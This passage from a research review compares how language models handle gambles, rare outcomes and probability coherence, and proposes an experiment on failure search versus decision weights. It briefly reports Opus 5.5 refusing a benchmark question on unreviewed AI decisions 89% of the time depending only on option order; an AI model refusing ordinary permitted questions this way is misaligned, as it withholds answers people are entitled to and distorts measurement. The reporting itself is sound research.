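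Engineers are also trying language models on older methods such as HAZOP, in which a team works through a plant and asks what would happen if, say, the pressure rose too high. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) cites several studies of this kind. But no published study seems to compare hazard lists from smaller and larger models, or from shorter and longer reasoning, with the same expert list. More reasoning very likely helps models find more failures in some cases, but nobody seems to have measured how many of the extra entries are real.

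### Gambles with even odds

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, and looked for the sure amount at which each model switched. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. Because the sure amounts were whole numbers, a risk-neutral model, one whose choices depend only on the average, scores about 9.5.

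GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, so it would give up about two tokens to avoid the gamble. GPT-5.1 switched at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The smaller versions changed less regularly. The smallest GPT-4 model switched at 8.97 and the smallest GPT-5.4 model at 7.06, but by GPT-5.6 every size was within half a token of neutral. A more capable model here means one from a later generation, which combines changes in size and training.

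Reasoning had a similar effect. Early models came closer to neutral when they had to explain their thinking before answering, and when they saw all the sure amounts together. Both make it easier to calculate and compare averages. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) compared reasoning models with and, where possible, without thinking. Without thinking, models' choices often barely changed as one option became better on average. Like Beth, who sometimes chose lotteries at random, such a model can look cautious or bold depending on which options the researchers offer.

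Language models still show some caution when it doesn't lower their average payoff. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) tested nine models. When a gamble and a sure amount were worth the same on average, most took the gamble only 11% to 38% of the time. But the models did not consistently weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

The newer models were also more cautious when the stakes were high. Mikaelson and colleagues offered even-odds gambles with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million, keeping the payoffs in the same proportions. The table shows roughly how much of that average each model would give up to avoid the gamble.

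| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of neutral | within 4% of neutral |

The four frontier models were more cautious than the two weaker ones at high stakes, although all six saw the same outcomes and odds. This is the best evidence in these studies that more capable models are more cautious for some reason other than considering more failure scenarios. But it is probably not evidence of heavier decision weights. If a model gave the worse outcome a fixed extra weight and valued money in proportion to its amount, it would give up the same percentage at every scale. The percentage instead rose with the stakes, which suggests that the models value each extra dollar less when sums are large, or that they imitate people,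 who are also more cautious with large sums.

### When a model looks beyond the numbers

Mikaelson and colleagues also put even-odds gambles into 13 realistic stories. Most models stayed close to risk neutral, but Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of the stories. In one, it had to choose between a certain return of 6% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2% for a teachers' pension fund. Opus 5 wrote that the gamble had the higher average return, 7%, but chose the certain 6%. It explained that a 2% return could leave the fund unable to pay what it owed, which could mean lower pensions or higher contributions from teachers and taxpayers.

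This looks like a wider search for failure scenarios, because the question gave only two returns and Opus 5 added what might follow from the worse one. If these consequences are real, an agent could refuse the gamble without giving the bad outcome extra decision weight. But Opus 5 also mentioned the fund manager's legal and ethical duty to be prudent, which is a reason for caution that doesn't depend on finding more failure scenarios.

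In another story, Opus 5 was asked how many decisions an AI system should make without human review. The options were 14 in every 100 for certain, or an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. Opus 5 chose 14 and explained that it did not value independence for its own sake. If so, it was turning down something it did not want, and the choice is weak evidence of how it weighs risk. Opus 5 also said the looser rules might be flawed without anyone noticing, so a single answer can combine a difference in values with a new failure scenario.

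In most other model families, newer versions paid less attention to the story. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other models classify the explanations behind 13,538 choices that went against the better average, plus a sample of those that followed it. Most of the older models had calculated the average correctly but then chose against it because of details in the story. Among the choices that followed the average, the share of GPT explanations that ignored the story rose from 35% to 93% between generations. So these models became more likely to gamble while their explanations covered fewer considerations, the opposite of what we would expect if more capable models always considered more.

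The researchers point out that the explanations may not show what produced the choices. A model may also leave something out of a short answer because it has already considered and dismissed it.

### Models and rare outcomes

A test with even odds can't show how a model weighs a 1% chance of disaster. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares 20 models using lotteries with uneven odds. It fits a weighting curve like Tversky and Kahneman's, in which an exponent below 1 gives rare outcomes extra weight. The table shows the exponents for models with and without training to reason before they answer.

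| Models compared | Conversational version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.81 | 1.16 |
| DeepSeek-Chat and R1 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 | 2.17 | 0.81 |

There is no consistent pattern. The 360 people in the study had an exponent of 0.79, close to that of most models. Reasoning models differed in choosing the same option far more reliably, regardless of which option came first or whether the researchers described the outcomes as gains or losses. Larger models generally came closer to choosing the option with the best average payoff, but training in mathematical reasoning made more difference than size.

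These exponents are weak evidence about weights, because the researchers used only three basic pairs of lotteries. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always picks the lottery with the better average payoff. That agent's exponent is 1, yet the models' exponents were between 0.81 and 0.84. When a model nearly always chooses the better option, many different curves fit its choices equally well. A second version of the formula changed the human exponent from 0.79 to 0.13, and Ge and colleagues advise caution about the exact values.

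*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found, by contrast, that in one task all the models tested behaved as if unlikely events were even less likely than they were, and did so more than people did. Differences in the tasks or the models may explain the disagreement, but neither study shows that greater capability makes models overweight rare failures.

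Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a broader range of outcomes. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. They then compared the value a model placed on a lottery with the average value of the lottery's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The two values tended to be closer in more capable models, as measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

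The same was true when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the value a model gives to "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should equal the average value it gives to the individual Democrats who might win, weighted by their chances. The correlation between exam score and the size of the gap between two such values was −0.68. This suggests that more capable models' weights are closer to probabilities, as with people who score higher on reasoning tests. But the average gap across many lotteries can be small even if the error is large on the few with very unlikely outcomes, and its size doesn't show whether the model was too cautious or too bold.

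### Whether the parts add up

If a model lists more failures but can't give them consistent probabilities, the total probability it calculates isn't very informative. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models broke the rules of probability in ways similar to people, though the best models now follow those rules much better.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked models for the probability of an event and then, in separate sessions, for the probabilities needed to calculate it. Suppose a model puts the chance that a valve is faulty at 0.3, and the chance of a leak at 0.9 if it is faulty and 0.2 if not. Its direct estimate for a leak should be

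0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from such calculations by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had the largest gap of the seven tested, equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%.

Models that reasoned for longer were not more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned for 400 to 500 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Grok 4.7 used 4,400 to 7,200 and were less coherent. Each model was also no more consistent on the question wordings that led it to reason for longer. However, Potash tested each model at only one reasoning setting, so deliberately increasing a model's reasoning might still help.

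The models also did not all err in the same direction. Gemini's direct estimates tended to be lower than the totals calculated from its estimates of the parts, much like the subadditivity that psychologists find in people, while Haiku's and DeepSeek V4-Pro's tended to be higher.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a stock's return was to fall within various ranges. In one particularly inconsistent set of answers, two neighbouring ranges got probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but the combined range got 0.8167. They measured inconsistency by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's answers, which ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit was higher when questions linked several stocks or days, which suggests that models may also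 be inconsistent on fault trees, where many events depend on each other.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports the most direct test of unpacking. The study tested Jev, a system that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning switched off. Exactly one of three labels applied to each item, so "the label is not X" meant the same as "the label is either Y or Z". Support theory predicts a higher estimate for the second version because it names the possibilities. Neither system showed this effect. When asked about each label separately, however, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average, instead of the 1 they should total. Qwen showed no such excess.

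This doesn't settle whether a list of failures would raise a model's estimate. Every question already defined all three labels, so naming two of them again couldn't remind the model of anything it had missed. In the car experiment, people overlooked causes that the diagram left out, so a similar test for models would have to leave out causes too.

### Copied answers and real tasks

A model may have seen a famous puzzle during training and learned the answer without learning the principle. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave Jev a classic question about whether a person is more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Having the job must be at least as likely as having the job and belonging to the group. Jev answered correctly all 500 times, but it was wrong all 500 times after the researchers edited the question while keeping its logic. Ge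 and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by writing lotteries that resembled the classic ones without copying them.

Models can also pick up attitudes to risk from what they read. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, showed GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B summaries of research on how much more people mind losses than they enjoy equal gains. The summaries gave ratios of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07, and the models' own choices were more loss averse after they read a higher figure. The prompt told the models to use only the information provided, which makes this result less surprising. But in another experiment, which had no such instruction, the models favoured a currency after reading that people would rather have 12 units of it than 11 of another. The two currencies were worth the same, so this was no evidence of which one people liked better.

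Irrelevant changes in wording affect some models much more than others. In the token gamble, Opus 5's switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or separately, while the switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 did not move. Mikaelson and colleagues call Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but their figures show the opposite. Opus 5.5 refused to answer the question about unreviewed decisions 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. Counting these refusals as risk aversion would measure a reaction to the wording.

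A model may also choose differently in a lottery than when it can fail at a task. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 10, and declining to answer earns nothing. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 10/11, or about 91%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that when penalties were high, models kept answering even when their stated confidence implied they should decline. They acted as if failure had too little weight, or as if their decisions relied on a different level of confidence from the one they reported.

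*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also compared models' decisions with their own estimates of success, and found the opposite tendency, risk aversion, in every model. The study assumed that each model used its stated probabilities as decision weights, and attributed all of the model's caution to how it valued profit. Extra decision weight on failure could have produced some of the same choices.

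### Measuring breadth and weight together

No published study seems to measure both breadth of search and decision weights in the same models. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) has part of the design, because its models assess a risk before they decide what to do, in tasks such as flying a drone or treating patients. An experiment on both claims would also have to record which failures a model thought of, and then remove any differences between the lists. It could have four steps:

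1. Researchers build simulated plants with known failures and run them often enough to learn how frequently each occurs. The plants should be new, so that models can't have memorised the answers.
2. The same model lists the ways each plant could fail, with a short, medium or long limit on its reasoning. Engineers who don't know which limit produced which list merge the duplicates, strike out the false entries and calculate the coverage.
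3. In separate sessions, the model estimates the probability of each failure on its list, of any failure not on the list, and of the plant failing at all.
4. The model gets a complete list of failures with their true probabilities, identical for every reasoning limit, and states the most it would pay to remove one failure or all of them. Many of the probabilities should be 1% or lower.

The table shows what the two claims predict, using the numbers for agents A, B and C from the start. Any failure subtracts 1,000 points, and every point counts equally. In the last column, longer reasoning raises each decision weight to 1.8 times the probability.

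| Measurement | Short reasoning | Long reasoning, if only breadth grows | Long reasoning, if only weight grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, distinct failures listed | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Total estimated risk | 0.02 | 0.036 | 0.02 |
| Price to remove all the risk on its own list | 20 | 36 | 36 |
| Price to remove all eight failures on the supplied list | 36 | 36 | 65 |
| Price to remove one supplied failure with a probability of 0.009 | 9 | 9 | 16 |

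With its own list, the model would pay 36 after long reasoning whichever claim was true, but the supplied list separates them.

A model that reasons for longer might still suspect that the supplied list is incomplete. The researchers should therefore ask it again to estimate the total risk before it names a price. If its estimate is above 0.036, some of its caution comes from believing the risk is higher, not from decision weights. They should also repeat the questions with losses of 10 and 100,000 points, since frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose even when the odds stayed the same.

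To test the effect of model size, the researchers would need to compare smaller and larger models with the same kind of training. They could also check whether the points a model offers to remove a failure match what it does, by having it run the simulated plant with a fixed maintenance budget. If a model offers 9 points to remove a failure but never spends them when it runs the plant, its offer doesn't show how much weight it gives that failure.
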